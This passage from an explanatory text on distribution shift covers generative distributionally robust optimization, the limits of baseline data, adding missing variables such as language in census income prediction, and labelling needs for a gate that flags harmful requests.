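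*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) extends the idea to any generator that can produce samples for the current conditions, even if the designer cannot see inside it. The ambiguity set contains those outputs of a chosen family of generators that lie within a fixed distance of the original generator's output. The distance is the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed variant of the Wasserstein distance that can be estimated from samples.

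In rare conditions, their method reduced inventory regret, the extra loss compared with the best possible decision, by 60 per cent. It also halved collisions in navigation tests with SocialGAN, a model that predicts how pedestrians will move. Both figures compare the method with decisions that rely entirely on the original generator, so they do not show how much an ordinary Wasserstein ball would have helped. The search for the worst generator may also miss the true worst case, and the loss it finds would then be too low to serve as a certificate.

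A generative ambiguity set limits the worst case to patterns the generator has learned. This rules out many impossible shifts, but it can also rule out a new attack that breaks those patterns.

### Why baseline data cannot reveal a new relation

None of these methods can learn from baseline data alone how the correct answers will change. For instance, Yang and colleagues' synthetic environments change the mix of inputs but keep the relation between input and answer fixed.

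In the earlier example of a flaw in a server program, suppose that a tenth of all requests ask about version A and another tenth about version B, and that all of these are harmless in the baseline. Next month attackers will discover a flaw in one version, and every question about that version will become harmful. The baseline data are the same whichever version has the flaw, so the designer cannot use them to decide which questions to refuse.

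| Rule for the two versions | Wrong decisions if A has the flaw | Wrong decisions if B has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 10% of requests | 10% of requests |
| Refuse both | 10% | 10% |
| Refuse only A | 0% | 20% |
| Refuse only B | 20% | 0% |

Every rule averages 10 per cent over the two possibilities. An ambiguity set that contains both can lead the designer to refuse both versions, which is sensible if accepting a harmful request is much worse than refusing a harmless one. But the set doesn't show which version is affected. That information has to come from outside the baseline data, for example from a security researcher's report or next month's labelled requests.

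### Adding a variable or labelling target cases

When a relation seems to change because a variable is missing, adding that variable can remove the apparent change, which no ambiguity set can do. Suppose that, in one occupation, 90 per cent of people who speak fluent English have a high income, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. Three quarters of the people in this occupation are fluent in one region and one quarter in another. If a classifier has no data on language, the relation between occupation and income seems to differ between the regions, because 70 per cent of people in the occupation have high incomes in the first and 30 per cent in the second.

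No classifier that ignores language can have an error rate below 50 per cent in both regions. One that predicts a high income for everyone is wrong 30 per cent of the time in the first region and 70 per cent in the second, and the opposite prediction reverses these figures. Without language, the best robust rule is to toss a fair coin. A classifier that uses language can predict a high income for fluent speakers only, which gives an error rate of 10 per cent in both regions.

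Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, give figures for the earlier California and Puerto Rico example. They trained a tree ensemble on 20,000 Californian census records to predict income and tested it in Puerto Rico.

| Inputs | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| Original variables | 81.7% | 71.4% |
| With a language variable | 81.8% | 79.7% |

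Using the language variable removed 29 per cent of the errors in Puerto Rico without reducing accuracy in California. Robust training usually lowers baseline accuracy to protect the worst mix of groups, as the group-based method of Hu and colleagues generally did.

Liu and colleagues looked for where the relation had changed by training one model on Californian answers and another on Puerto Rican answers, both on the inputs that the two places share. They then fitted a small decision tree to the differences between the models' predictions. For the tree ensemble, one region with large differences consisted of college-educated women aged 31 or older who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, law and education. This procedure used 4,000 records from Puerto Rico, so the improvement shows what a designer can achieve after the shift has begun. To choose the right variable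 in advance, someone would have had to anticipate that language would matter.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding 250 labelled Puerto Rican cases to the training data, either at random or from the region where the relation had changed. They conclude that a small amount of target data used for validation "goes a long way". Even without retraining, 250 random cases would usually reveal a drop in accuracy of this size. At a true accuracy of 71.4 per cent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2.9 percentage points, well below the 10-point drop.

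A few labels can help a model more if it already has a useful representation of the inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* combines a language model's representations of table rows with a few labelled target cases to address relation shifts.

A gate requires more labelling because harmful requests are rare. If 1 per cent of requests are harmful, the owner has to label about 2,500 random requests to find 25 harmful ones. Those 25 are usually enough to detect a fall of 0.6 in the average score of harmful requests, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. The owner can label fewer requests by sampling more heavily from those that score near the threshold or come from new accounts, then correcting the estimates for the uneven sampling. While reviewers label the first cases, the gate still has to handle traffic, and a robust threshold can limit the harm from shifts the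 designer anticipated.
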